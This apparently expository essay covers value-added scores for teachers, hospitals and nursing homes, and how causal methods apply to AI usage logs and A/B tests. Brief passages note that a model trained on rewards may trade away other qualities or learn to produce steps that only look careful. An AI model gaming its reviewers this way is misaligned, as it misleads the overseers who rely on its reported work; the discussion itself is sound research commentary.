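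Sheri Lederman's case illustrates the worry about individuals. Lederman, a New York teacher with 18 years' experience, scored 14 out of 20 one year and 1 out of 20 the next. She sued, and the state withdrew the rating. Pivovarova, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger (2016), who recount the case in the magazine *Phi Delta Kappan*, also surveyed researchers who had published on value-added. Of the 33 who replied, only two thought consequences could currently be attached to the scores, though most could imagine conditions that would justify it. About half of those contacted didn't reply. The sample also came from leading education journals, which matters because economists and education scholars interpret the evidence differently, according to *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models* (Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues, 2023).

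The disagreement is partly about which error matters. The economist Jesse Rothstein and Chetty's team disagree about how much of the measured difference between teachers is real. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) reply to Rothstein that the competing estimates are between 86 and 96 percent and that policy does not depend on which is right. If the scores exaggerate real differences by a tenth, the gain from selecting teachers by them is a tenth smaller than expected but may still be large. Rothstein also asks how far each teacher's score is likely to be from her own true effect, which an average does not measure.

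Suppose two teachers both score −4, but their true effects are −9 and +1. The scores are right on average, so replacing both with average teachers produces the expected average gain of 4 points. But one class gains 9 points while the other loses 1, because its original teacher was better than average. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that their research design measures the average error in teachers' scores, not the error in any individual teacher's score.

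They also answered the statisticians in *Discussion of the American Statistical Association's Statement (2014) on Using Value-Added Models* (2014). According to a summary by the National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ), they cite studies in which value-added captures teachers' direct effects once the model controls for earlier scores. They add that value-added predicts college attendance, earnings and teenage pregnancy, and that the part of achievement teachers do control is worth measuring. *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* (2016) takes the statisticians' side. It mainly objects that randomly assigning pupils within a school can't show whether scores fairly compare teachers in different schools.

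The reply, which Ravitch (2014) reproduces in *KrazyTA Deconstructs VAM and ASA*, ends with two concessions. The first is that principals' evaluations, pupils' ratings or classroom observation may turn out to predict teachers' long-term effects better than value-added does. The second is that high stakes may lead teachers to teach to the test or cheat. Chetty and colleagues said nobody yet had the evidence to judge how large this danger was. The statisticians had raised the same difficulty, noting that the studies supporting value-added came from districts where little depended on the scores, and that the relationship they found might not hold once teachers' jobs depended on the scores.

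### Informative until something depends on them

The psychologist Donald Campbell expected such a breakdown. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) states what is now known as Campbell's law, that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. *Campbell's Law* gives his example of police forces judged by the share of crimes they solve. Officers can corrupt the figure by leaving complaints unrecorded until they have solved them. They can also distort the police work itself by offering a suspect a lighter sentence for confessing to crimes he didn't commit.

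According to a contributor to Ravitch's blog, Chetty called Campbell's law "Campbell's Conjecture" while testifying in a California court case. The label is partly fair, because Campbell described a tendency without estimating its size. A school therefore can't use the law to predict whether a score will lose a tenth of its value under pressure or nearly all of it.

Campbell's police officers are dishonest. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model, usually called the multitask model, in which a reward can do harm even when everyone is honest. A simple version has a teacher who puts an amount of effort t into skills that the test covers and u into things it doesn't, such as curiosity. The school pays a bonus b for each unit of t and cannot measure u. The teacher also cares about her pupils and values each unit of either kind at a. Her effort costs her ½t²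 + ½u² + ktu, where k, between 0 and 1, says how strongly the two tasks compete for her energy. She therefore chooses t and u to maximise

(a + b)t + au − ½t² − ½u² − ktu

At the best choice, a little more of either kind of effort gains her nothing. This gives two equations, a + b = t + ku and a = u + kt, with the solution

t = a/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)

u = a/(1 + k) − kb/(1 − k²)

Each unit of tested effort the bonus adds removes k units of untested effort. If a is 6 and k is 0.5, a teacher without a bonus puts 4 units into each. A bonus of 1.5 raises her tested effort to 6 and lowers her untested effort to 3. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit to pupils, the total value rises from 8 to 9. If untested effort is instead worth 3 per unit, the total falls from 16 to 15, even though the measured results improve.

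The best bonus follows from the same equations. Let a unit of tested effort be worth v to pupils and a unit of untested effort w. A small increase in the bonus then benefits pupils in proportion to v − kw. It costs the teacher in proportion to b, because she is already working on the tested task past the point where she would have stopped without pay. Gain and cost balance at

b = v − kw

This is the value of the tested work minus the value of the work it displaces. The school should pay the full value v when the tasks don't compete, and no bonus when kw is greater than v. In the extreme case, where k is 1, even a tiny bonus draws all effort to the tested task, so a school that needs some of both should pay a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom also allow for luck in the measure, which makes the best bonus even smaller because a teacher who dislikes risk has to be compensated for it.

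Under this model, removing all rewards tied to the score is justified only where unmeasured work is valuable and easily displaced. In other cases the reward should be weakened but kept, so the model doesn't support the view that nothing should ever depend on the score.

Training a language model can produce a similar trade-off, even though the model doesn't tire. When a developer rewards one quality, training moves the model's parameters toward it, and other qualities may suffer. Meta limited this movement by penalizing AdLlama for drifting from its original model, somewhat as the burden of extra effort limits how far a teacher shifts. Developers can also measure and reward a second quality, which is often harder for a school. That isn't always enough, since Meta's chatbot became less helpful as hearts were given more weight, even though Meta also rewarded helpfulness.

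### Judging the work instead of the result

If rewarding results distorts the work, a supervisor could judge the work directly. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues trace this choice back to a 1917 article by Pittenger. He thought results would be the ideal basis for judging a teacher if one could measure all of them and isolate her contribution, but he advised against using them because neither was possible. Value-added models are meant to isolate the teacher's contribution. The multitask model describes what can go wrong when a school rewards results without measuring all of them.

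In AI, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made a similar proposal in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They would divide a task into steps that people can understand and judge each step, instead of training the whole system on its final result. Training a system that advises a town on a flood barrier can't wait thirty years for the outcome, but a reviewer can check now whether the system used the right rainfall records. Judging steps also weakens the incentive for a model to reach a good result by methods its supervisors would reject.

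The main objection is that someone judging the process can miss what only the outcome reveals. A reviewer may approve a software fix that reads well but fails on a customer's data, or reject an unfamiliar method that works. The Brookings response makes the same complaint about classroom observers who rate very different teachers alike. Campbell's law also applies to reviewers' scores, because a model trained on them may learn to write steps that only look careful.

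Teachers' value-added scores and observation ratings often disagree. *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* cites four studies that found correlations below 0.4, and offers three possible reasons: the measures may capture different parts of good teaching, one may be very noisy, or one may fail to measure teaching properly. It then argues that combining the two would be uninformative. That doesn't follow, because if each captures a different part of good teaching, the combination is more informative than either alone. Finding out which explanation is right requires a later result that neither measure includes, such as how pupils fare as adults.

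So developers could compromise by rewarding a model for its steps and using outcomes, averaged over many cases, to check the reviewers. If users keep deleting edits that reviewers rated highly, the reviewers are probably looking for the wrong things.

### The facts in dispute

The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Value-added measures of teachers* traces most of the debate to three questions. The first is whether the scores reflect teaching or the way schools sort pupils into classes. If sorting explains much of the scores, the teacher Kane considers the better bet may be no better than the others. The second is whether a few years of data are accurate enough to act on, given how much of a score is luck. The third is whether teachers who raise this year's test scores also improve their pupils' later lives. Developers face a similar question when they treat a kept edit or a heart as a sign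 of lasting usefulness.

Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward the average, might make individual adjusted scores safe enough to use in decisions, but only if luck is the main source of error. Campbell's law doesn't specify how much gaming a reward provokes, and Chetty and colleagues had too little evidence in 2014 to take a position on that question.

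## Do adjusted outcomes measure the provider or the people it served?

A value-added score is fair to a teacher only if the baseline accounts for every difference between her pupils and other teachers' pupils that affects their results. The data behind the baseline can't show whether it does, because the differences in question were never recorded. Economists have therefore looked for outside evidence, some by checking whether the models attribute to teachers results they could not have caused. Others have studied pupils and patients who changed provider for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and compared their outcomes with those predicted from their providers' scores.

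### Teachers who seem to change the past

A fifth-grade teacher cannot affect what her pupils learned in fourth grade. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), Jesse Rothstein used this fact to test value-added models, estimating the "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains with data from North Carolina. These effects should be close to zero if schools assign pupils in ways unrelated to anything the models leave out. Rothstein found large effects, and all three of the common models he tested failed, including one that allows pupils to grow at different rates.

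The impossible effects come from the way schools form classes. If a principal puts children who had a good fourth-grade year with one particular fifth-grade teacher, knowing who taught a child in fifth grade helps to predict the child's gain in fourth. This may also distort the teacher's own score, depending on what made the earlier year good. Suppose a girl would normally score 60, 65 and 70 at the end of third, fourth and fifth grade, but lucky guesses give her 69 in fourth grade. If she then scores 70 in fifth grade, she appears to have gained 1 point that year instead of 5. In a model based on gains, a teacher with a whole class of such pupils looks 4 points worse than she is. A model that multiplies last year's score by 0.8 reduces the error only to 3.2 points.

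*Assessing the Rothstein Test* (Goldhaber and Chaplin, 2012) reports that Rothstein suspected such a pattern, in which a weaker year tends to follow a good one. He warned that policies based on the models would "reward or punish teachers who do not deserve it". Goldhaber and Chaplin replied that a model can fail his test even when it measures every teacher correctly. They focus on a version of the test that checks whether this year's teacher predicts pupils' scores from two years ago, after the model accounts for last year's scores.

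A hypothetical school shows how this can happen. Half the pupils scored 50 in third grade and half scored 70. In each half, some pupils had the same score in fourth grade and others learned enough to gain 10 points, so the fourth-grade scores are 50, 60, 70 and 80. Using only these scores, the principal puts everyone with 70 or more in one fifth-grade class and everyone else in another. The first class consists entirely of pupils who scored 70 in third grade, and the second of pupils who scored 50. Within each class, the fourth-grade score gives no information about the third-grade score, so a regression attributes the whole 20-point difference in third-grade scores to the fifth-grade teachers. Yet if fifth-grade results depend only on fourth-grade scores and teaching, a model that controls for fourth-grade scores estimates both teachers' effects correctly.

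Rothstein's test checks whether teacher assignments are related to the unexplained part of an old score, but bias arises when they are related to the unexplained part of the current score. Goldhaber and Chaplin used simulations to confirm that sound models can fail the test, and they point out that a biased model can pass it.

*Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models* (Kinsler, 2012) found a different fault in Rothstein's test, which performed badly in simulations with samples as small as his. To test the model that gives each pupil their own growth rate, Rothstein needed pupils who had stayed at one school for several years, which left only a handful per teacher. With so few, groups of pupils who later share a fifth-grade teacher will differ by chance in their earlier gains.

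Kinsler designed a test better suited to small samples and applied it to the same North Carolina pupils. The model still failed the test when he assumed that a teacher's effect never fades. When he let the effect fade at a more realistic rate, he found no significant sign that schools sort pupils on anything the model leaves out. Rothstein's original test still indicated a problem at that rate, so the reversal depends on both the new test and the fading. It is reasonable to assume fading, since Rothstein found that teachers' measured effects fade very quickly. However, Kinsler may have found no sign of sorting because he had too little data. Rothstein's result remains good evidence that schools sort pupils on past results, but it doesn't show how much the sorting distorts teachers' scores.

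### Assigning pupils by lot

Random assignment gives a more direct answer. In 2008 Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger reported an experiment that assigned classes to teachers at random, then compared the classes' results with the teachers' value-added, estimated from earlier years of ordinary teaching. Kane and other researchers reported another experiment in 2013 as part of the Measures of Effective Teaching project. Chetty and colleagues contrast both experiments with Rothstein's finding, and note that Kane and Staiger found no evidence of bias from unrecorded differences between pupils.

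Such an experiment also provides a way to define the size of the bias. Suppose that pupils who draw a teacher rated 1 point higher go on to score λ points higher on average. Chetty and colleagues define forecast bias as

B = 1 − λ

If λ is 1, the ratings are right on average and forecast bias (B) is zero. If a predicted gap of 5 points turns out to be 4, λ is 0.8 and B is 20 percent.

When pupils switch classes after the draw, researchers still compare them by the class they drew, because comparing the classes as they ended up would bring back the sorting that the draw removed. Suppose one teacher is 4 points better than another, and a quarter of each class switches to the other teacher. The better teacher then teaches 75 percent of the pupils who drew her and 25 percent of those who didn't, so the pupils who drew her score only 2 points higher on average. Dividing 2 by 0.5, the difference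 between those two shares, gives the full 4 points. Economists call the draw an instrument, because it changes who teaches a pupil without affecting the pupil's results in any other way. The same method works when chance only makes people more likely to use one provider.

A developer can run this kind of check with an A/B test. Suppose that adjusted data from ordinary usage logs show users keeping a larger share of edits from one version of a coding assistant than from another, with a lead of 5 percentage points. If a large randomised test then shows a lead of only 3 points, forecast bias is 40 percent, and the baseline probably doesn't account for some difference between the two versions' users.

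### When a teacher leaves

Chetty and colleagues wanted a more precise estimate than the experiments could give, and they got one from ordinary staff turnover. In their district, 30 percent of teachers moved to a different grade at the same school the following year, and another 12 percent switched schools or left the district.

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and one teacher leaves and is replaced by someone whose estimated value-added is 0.3 higher. If the estimates are right and the new cohort resembles the last one, the average fourth-grade score should rise by a third of 0.3, or 0.1. If it rises by only 0.09, forecast bias is 10 percent. Comparing whole grades avoids bias from how principals sort pupils between classes, because the average includes every child. The team again estimated value-added from other years, this time leaving out both of the years being compared.

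Forecast bias across the district was 2.6 percent, which is not significantly different from zero, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 9.1 percent. The estimate depends on the assumption that cohorts don't change when teachers do. That is plausible from one year to the next, since few parents change a child's school because one teacher has left. Chetty and colleagues also found that when a grade's measured teaching quality rose in one subject, its scores in the other subject did not rise. If stronger cohorts had arrived along with the better teachers, both subjects would probably have improved.

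The team also measured the bias from some factors that school records leave out. Using tax records, they estimated how much family income, parents' marital status, home ownership, retirement saving and the mother's age would raise or lower each pupil's expected score. Children from richer families had slightly better teachers, but the connection disappeared once the model controlled for last year's scores. Omitting the family information produced forecast bias of only 0.2 percent. When the team applied the same method to scores from two years earlier, they found the sorting that Rothstein had detected, but it produced forecast bias of only 2.2 percent.

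Controlling for a pupil's own earlier scores cuts forecast bias in value-added models from more than 40 percent to about 5 percent, and adding all the other controls lowers it only to 2.6 percent. A child's ability, family and previous schooling have already affected last year's score, so including it accounts for many influences that nobody measured separately. For an assistant that edits code, the nearest equivalent is how often the same user kept edits before getting the version under test.

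### Rothstein repeats the study

Rothstein later repeated the turnover study in North Carolina and got similar results, but he objected to the method. He found that when a grade's new teachers had higher value-added than the old ones, its pupils also tended to have scored higher the year before. The new teachers could not have caused those earlier scores, so the pattern suggested that teachers were getting credit for stronger cohorts. When Rothstein controlled for the change in earlier scores, 93.3 percent of the predicted difference between teachers remained.

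Chetty and colleagues replied in 2017 that some of the teachers were already at the school. If a good fourth-grade teacher moves up to fifth grade with her pupils, the fifth grade gains a better teacher and pupils with higher earlier scores, which she helped to produce. Controlling for those scores therefore removes some of the teacher's real effect. A lucky run of good years at a school also raises both its pupils' earlier scores and the value-added estimates of the teachers who worked there. When Chetty and colleagues simulated data in which their assumptions held perfectly, Rothstein's test still indicated a problem.

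Their own data support this explanation. In New York, a 1-point rise in a grade's average value-added was associated with a 0.171-point rise in its pupils' earlier scores. Excluding teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before reduced this figure to 0.052, which is not significantly different from zero, and excluding every teacher who had moved within the school reduced it to 0.031. Neither exclusion significantly affected the estimate of forecast bias, and researchers found the same pattern in North Carolina and Los Angeles. Rothstein had still found a real relationship with earlier scores, where the original paper had reported none.

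Rothstein also objected that the study left out teachers with no value-added estimate. These teachers, most of whom taught for only a year or two, accounted for 16 percent of the teacher records in New York. When he filled in values for the missing teachers in North Carolina, the share of the predicted difference that remained fell to 86 percent. Chetty and colleagues answered that filled-in values add errors to the predictions, which flatten the slope even when the original scores are unbiased. They looked at schools with no missing data and found no evidence of forecast bias in any of the three places. The standard error there is about 4 percentage points, so the result is evidence against a bias of 14 percent, but the test could easily miss one of 5 percent.

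Rothstein also found that changes in teacher quality in North Carolina had a small correlation with the share of pupils from low-income families. Controlling for such characteristics lowered the slope from 93.3 to 89.8 percent. This finding is harder to dismiss because family income isn't a test score, so the argument about luck and earlier teaching doesn't apply to it. Chetty and colleagues found no such correlation in New York, so teacher turnover may be closer to a random experiment in some school systems than in others.

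### Ambulances and closed hospitals

Doctors can't assign stroke patients to hospitals at random, but in many American cities chance partly determines which ambulance answers the call. Some emergency services send competing ambulance companies in rotation, and others send whichever vehicle is nearest. The companies tend to favour different hospitals. Doyle, Graves and Gruber's *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* cites an earlier study of New Yorkers living in the same postal codes as public hospitals. City fire department ambulances took 64 percent of their patients to the public hospital, and private non-profit ambulances took 29 percent.

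Doyle and colleagues used the ambulance company as an instrument. They studied 546,700 emergency admissions of Medicare patients between 2008 and 2012, for 29 conditions that leave people little choice about going to hospital. For each patient, they averaged the quality scores of the hospitals where the ambulance company had taken its other patients. They then compared patients from the same postal code who rode with different companies. If a company's other patients went to hospitals with a death rate 1 point higher, its next patient went to one with a rate about 0.55 points higher on average. Patients' ages and recorded illnesses differed little between companies.

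The study compared hospitals whose published, risk-adjusted death rates were about 2.6 percentage points apart. Going to the worse hospital raised a patient's chance of dying within 30 days by 2.1 points, from an average of 17 percent. Given the standard error, the plausible range is about 0.5 to 3.7 points. The published rates therefore reflect something that hospitals cause, though the size of the effect is uncertain. An ordinary comparison that ignored which ambulance company carried each patient gave only 1.1 points. Better hospitals may treat patients who are sicker in ways that billing records miss, which would make those hospitals look worse than they are.

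A score that predicts one outcome may not predict another. Among patients whom ambulance companies took to hospitals more or less by chance, those taken to hospitals with readmission rates 3 percentage points higher were 2.7 points more likely to be readmitted. Their one-year mortality was only 0.5 points higher, which was not statistically significant (the standard error was 1 point). An insurer that chose hospitals with low readmission rates would probably reduce readmissions but would have little reason to expect fewer deaths.

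The ambulance study covers emergencies and mostly compares hospitals near each other. It also assumes that the ambulance companies provide equally good care on the way. Chandra and colleagues used a larger disruption, 754 American hospitals that closed or stopped treating short-term patients. When a hospital closes, all its patients have to go elsewhere, including those who would have arrived by car. Suppose that 17 percent of an area's patients used the closed hospital, a typical share in the study, and that its adjusted death rate was 5 percentage points higher than at neighbouring hospitals. If the adjusted rates are right, mortality across the area should fall by 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 percentage points.

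Chandra and colleagues compared such predictions with the actual change from the year before each closure to the year after, for patients with five common conditions. The table gives the share of the predicted difference that did not appear, first for unadjusted figures and then for risk-adjusted ones.

| Outcome | Without risk adjustment | With risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 40% | 7% or less |
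| Readmission within 30 days | 30% | 7% or less |
| Inpatient cost | 50% | About 40% |
| Length of stay | 50% | About 40% |

For the same patients and hospitals, the same method produced figures that were nearly unbiased for deaths and readmissions but badly exaggerated for cost and length of stay. Chandra and colleagues point out that health researchers usually expect the opposite because they think costs are easier to adjust than deaths. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may be because length of stay depends partly on things a diagnosis doesn't record, such as whether anyone at home can look after the patient. The confidence intervals for deaths and readmissions are wide, so these measures could be more biased than the central estimates suggest.

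The study also shows how a weak check can give false reassurance. When the team used all changes in where patients went, instead of only those caused by closures, the slopes for cost and length of stay were close to 1. This made the measures look almost unbiased, although the closures suggested a bias of about 40 percent. When patients choose their own hospital, unrecorded differences among them affect both the scores and the results used to check those scores. For the same reason, a developer who tests a model's adjusted score against next month's ordinary usage may find excellent agreement even if the score mostly reflects the users.

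Closures are not perfect experiments either. Patients who lose a good hospital may be better at finding a good replacement than patients who lose a bad one. Closures may also harm patients by disrupting their care, though Chandra and colleagues found little sign of this. Few of the closures made patients travel much further, so the results provide little evidence about isolated hospitals.

### Patients who leave before the measurement

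Nursing homes have an advantage over hospitals for studying value-added because staff measure patients' health when they arrive and again later. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2025), in *Producing Health*, used these assessments for about 6 million Medicare patients in 14,000 nursing homes. They combined the health measures into an index that estimates a patient's chance of going home within a week of the 30-day assessment. The average nursing home raised this chance by 4.9 percentage points in the first 30 days. Nursing homes at the 90th and 10th percentiles differed by 5.6 points, roughly equivalent to discharging a patient in the same health almost a week sooner.

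Even a detailed assessment at arrival can miss differences between patients that affect recovery. Patients choose their nursing home, and the families who choose most carefully may also help most with recovery. Einav and colleagues use distance to estimate how likely each patient was to choose each home, then use those estimates to correct for unrecorded differences between patients. People tend to use nearby homes, so someone who travels past several to reach a distant one probably has an unusual reason for choosing it. The correction works only if people who live near good homes don't tend to recover faster for other reasons.

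Many patients also leave before the 30-day assessment because they have recovered, died or returned to hospital. A home that quickly discharges its healthiest patients would look poor if researchers assessed only those who remained, so Einav and colleagues model each home's discharge decisions alongside patients' health. Schools rarely face this problem on such a scale, but AI products do, as when customers leave Intercom's agent without giving feedback.

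The resulting value-added scores correlate at only 0.23 with the official five-star ratings that families use to choose a home. That doesn't prove the ratings wrong, because they draw on inspections and staffing and may capture other aspects of quality. Nobody has yet checked the scores against random assignment or closures, so they depend on the model's assumptions in a way that Chandra and colleagues' mortality figures do not.

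### Right on average, wrong about one provider

Scores that pass the turnover or closure test can still be wrong about a particular provider. With enough years of data, luck averages out and a teacher's score settles at μ + b, where μ is her true effect and b is whatever the baseline consistently gets wrong about her pupils. Chetty and colleagues call this lasting error teacher-level bias. The slope in a randomised check would then be

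λ = Cov(μ, μ + b) / Var(μ + b)

If b is unrelated to true quality, this simplifies to Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + Var(b)], and forecast bias is the share of the variance in scores that comes from b. Because variance is in squared units, a small share can mean sizeable errors. In the 2017 reply, Chetty and colleagues use a version of their estimate with a forecast bias of about 4 percent. On this assumption, the standard deviation of b is √0.04, or a fifth, of the standard deviation of the scores. At Rothstein's 14 percent, it is 37 percent of that standard deviation. The dispute therefore makes little difference to a district's average gain but may matter a good deal to a teacher near the cutoff for dismissal.

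Individual errors can be even larger if schools give their better teachers the pupils who are hardest to help. The two teachers in the earlier example both score −4 but have true effects of −9 and +1. If two more teachers both score +4 and have true effects of −1 and +9, the slope across the four is 1, so forecast bias is zero, yet every score is wrong by 5 points.

Chetty and colleagues consider such a case unlikely because the errors would have to cancel exactly, with Cov(μ, b) equal to −Var(b) in the notation above. Their argument against exact cancellation is reasonable, but approximate cancellation requires less of a coincidence and is consistent with their confidence interval. They agree that researchers should estimate teacher-level bias directly.

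A district can also reduce forecast bias just by rescaling its scores. If it finds a slope of 0.8 and multiplies every teacher's score by 0.8, the new scores have a slope of 1. Its predictions are now right on average, but it still ranks teachers in the same order, with the same mistakes.

Using the same risk adjustment everywhere can also be unfair to particular providers. Doyle and colleagues describe two equally good hospitals. Each readmits 5 percent of its healthy patients, as the national model predicts, and 30 percent of its sick patients, when the model predicts 20 percent. If nine in ten of the first hospital's patients are healthy and nine in ten of the second's are sick, the first readmits 7.5 percent against an expected 6.5, and the second 27.5 percent against an expected 18.5. The first is 1 point worse than expected and the second 9 points worse, although any given patient would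 do equally well at either. The national model is correct for the average hospital, but the comparison is misleading because both hospitals do worse than average with sick patients and only the second treats many of them.

A provider's quality may also differ between the groups it serves. *Racial Differences in Nursing Home Value Added* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2025) estimated separate scores for Black and white patients at about 8,000 nursing homes. The health index rose over 30 days by an average of 6.1 points for white patients and 4.1 for Black patients. Most of the gap arose within the same homes. If Black patients had received the same average value-added as white patients at the same homes, the gap within local markets would have shrunk by more than three quarters. Distributing Black patients across homes in the same proportions as white patients would have shrunk it by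 only about 5 percent.

An average score hides this difference, and a Black patient who relied on it would usually expect too much. The separate scores may also mislead. Black patients were about 10 percentage points less likely than white patients to be back home after 30 days, and controlling for a detailed measure of health on arrival cut this gap to less than 4 points. If the remaining gap partly reflects conditions that the assessments missed, the model would attribute that part to the nursing home.

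### Carrying a result to a new place

Few providers will ever have their own experiment, so most scores depend on evidence from elsewhere. For job-training programmes, *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) compares estimates made without an experiment with randomised trials where both exist, then applies the method to sites and years that have no trial. Suppose the estimates of participants' earnings gains were wrong by +$300, −$100 and +$400 at three sites with trials. The average squared error is about 86,700, and its square root suggests an error of roughly $290 at a new site.

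That figure is valid only if the bias at the new site comes from the same distribution as the biases at the old ones. For job training, unrecorded traits such as motivation must affect who enrols, and what they earn, in broadly similar ways at the old and new sites. The teacher studies give this kind of assumption some support, since New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles produced similar slopes. But the studies all compared the same outcome and controlled for earlier scores on the same kind of test.

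Developers would be making a similar assumption if they used an A/B test with one group of customers to justify adjusted scores for another. They would also need to test each outcome separately, because an adjustment that works for kept edits could fail for return visits, just as the hospitals' death rates were accurate but their cost figures were not.

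## When users choose the model: nonrandom assignment in AI usage logs

Researchers who study hospitals had to look for closures and ambulance rotas to approximate random assignment. A language model provides some random assignment every time it writes, because it draws each output at random. That helps a developer compare outputs from the same model, but it doesn't help compare two models when users chose which one to use.

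### Sampling as random assignment

Suppose a coding assistant can answer a certain request with a short fix or a full rewrite, and gives each half the time. The odds depend only on the model's input, which is the request and the files sent with it, so an impatient programmer and a patient one who send the same input are equally likely to get the rewrite. If users keep 60 percent of the short fixes and 50 percent of the rewrites, the gap must come from the outputs or from chance, even though nobody recorded who was patient.

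The comparison becomes unfair when a developer pools different contexts. Suppose half of all requests are easy, and the assistant gives a short fix to 80 percent of the easy requests and 20 percent of the hard ones, and a rewrite to the rest. Users keep 80 percent of answers to easy requests and 40 percent of answers to hard ones, whether the answer is a short fix or a rewrite. Across all requests, they keep 72 percent of short fixes and 48 percent of rewrites, entirely because the rewrites went mostly to hard requests. The developer can compare answers within each kind of request, or weight each outcome by one divided by the probability that the assistant would give that kind of answer to that kind of request. With those weights, short fixes and rewrites both have a keep rate of 60 percent.

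The weights must use probabilities from the version of the model that wrote the answer. For long outputs, these probabilities are tiny and the weights vary enormously, which makes old logs hard to reuse. Jackson and colleagues avoid most of this problem at Cursor by releasing a new version of Composer every few hours, so the model being trained is the same or almost the same as the one that produced the data.

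A developer can also accidentally lose the benefit of sampling. If the model always gives its most probable answer, there are no alternative answers to compare. If users can press "try again" and the log keeps only the last answer, the logged answers are the ones users stopped at and are no longer a random draw.

### A better model with harder work

Programmers tend to take their hardest problems to the model they think is strongest. A router, a program that picks the model for each request, may do the same to save money on easy work. In this invented example, the strong model beats the weak one by 10 points on both kinds of repository.

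| Model | Repositories | Tasks | Fixes kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Easy | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Strong | Hard | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Weak | Easy | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Weak | Hard | 200 | 80 | 40% |

Overall, users keep 58 percent of the strong model's fixes and 72 percent of the weak model's, so the strong model looks 14 points worse. The developer corrects this by calculating how each model would do on the same mix of tasks. If half the tasks were easy and half were hard, users would keep 70 percent of the strong model's fixes and 60 percent of the weak model's.

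A baseline that pools both models would correct only part of the error. Across the two models, users keep 82 percent of fixes in easy repositories and 48 percent in hard ones. Given its mix of tasks, the strong model would have an expected rate of 54.8 percent and beat it by 3.2 points, while the weak model would fall 3.2 points short of its own expected rate. The estimated gap would be 6.4 points instead of 10, because the strong model did most of the hard tasks and so raised the baseline for them. Estimating the effect of difficulty only within each model's own tasks, as Chetty and colleagues did within each teacher's classes, gives a 40-point difference between easy and hard repositories for both models. Adjusting for that difference recovers the full 10-point gap.

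The correction can account only for difficulty that the log records. If programmers also give the strong model the hardest bugs within the hard repositories, the corrected figures will still understate its performance.

Missing outcomes can bias a comparison just as much. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks of the same difficulty. The first succeeds on 60 and the second on 65, but half of the first model's 40 failures end in a crash that leaves no record. Its success rate in the log is 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, so it appears better. Cursor created this kind of gap when it discarded examples in which Composer issued a broken command. Random assignment would not have helped, because the records disappear after assignment. The developer has to count every task a model received and decide in advance how to score those without a result.

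### Separating what a model writes from how users judge it

Hidden differences between users are harder to deal with than repository difficulty, because no one can put them in a table. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates the result generously. Their causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, has five variables:

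- X is the recorded context, such as a prompt and the article to summarise.
- U is the user's hidden state, such as being in a hurry.
- A is the model used.
- M is the output.
- Y is the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The hidden state U affects both the choice of model A and the outcome Y, so raw comparisons are misleading. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that U has no effect on the output M once the context and the model are fixed, because the model has no other information about the user. They also assume that the choice of model affects the outcome only through the output. This second assumption would be false if users gave higher ratings to a famous brand or a faster answer, unless the developer treats brand and speed as part of the output.

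They combine three sources of data. The first is an ordinary usage log, which is large but reflects users' own choices. The others are a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and a simulator that replays any model on a stored context. Replay produces outputs without outcomes, since no user receives them. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when users with context x received output m. The theorem then gives the value of model a in context x, and its value over all contexts, as

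q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on x

μ(a) = E[q(X, a)]

The usage log appears in neither line. However large it is, the theorem doesn't need it.

Suppose two models, Terse and Full, summarize the same article. Terse writes a short summary 90 percent of the time and Full does so 20 percent of the time; otherwise, each writes a long one. Half the users are hurried and half are careful. In the log, every hurried user chose Terse and every careful user chose Full.

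| Share who approve | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried users | 70% | 20% |
| Careful users | 60% | 90% |
| Everyone who received one in the experiment | 65% | 55% |
| Everyone who received one in the log | 68% | 82% |

In the log, users approve 65 percent of Terse's summaries and 84 percent of Full's. Comparing summaries of the same length doesn't solve the problem, because nearly everyone who received a long one was careful, and careful users like long summaries. In the experiment, a random draw picks the model, and the length of each model's summaries doesn't depend on whether the user is in a hurry. Hurried and careful users therefore have the same 55 percent chance of a short summary, so the average approval rates, 65 percent for short summaries and 55 percent for long ones, compare the two lengths fairly. Weighting these rates by how often each model writes each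 length gives 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 55 = 64 percent for Terse and 57 percent for Full, which means the approval rates in the log put the two models in the wrong order.

The proof follows the same steps and needs three more conditions. Each user must judge a given output the same way in the log, in the experiment and afterwards. Replay must produce outputs with the same probabilities as live use, and only kinds of output that the experiment could have produced. The contexts in the experiment must represent the population the developer cares about.

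In this small case, the developer could skip replay and compare the approval rates of the two randomised groups. Replay is useful when there are many models and few ratings, because one user's rating of a short summary is evidence about every model that writes similar ones. Jin and Syrgkanis state the theorem only for models in the experiment. By the same reasoning, it should extend to a new model as long as its outputs resemble those that users rated in the experiment.

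The result also shows only that Terse is the better model if everyone has to use the same one. The users in the example had chosen well for themselves, and they approved about 75 percent of the outputs they received, more than they would have if they had all used either model. A developer who withdrew Full because of its lower value would cut careful users' approval from 84 to 63 percent.

The assumption least likely to hold in current products is that the user's hidden state has no effect on the output. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict the theorem to a single exchange for this reason. In a longer session, a skilled programmer notices that an agent is editing the wrong file and redirects it, so the final code depends on her skill as well as on the model. Running another model on her first message can't show how she would have steered it. A developer could still treat the conversation so far as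 the context and randomise only the next reply. That would identify the better next reply, but not which model is better to work with over a long session.

### What the logs added

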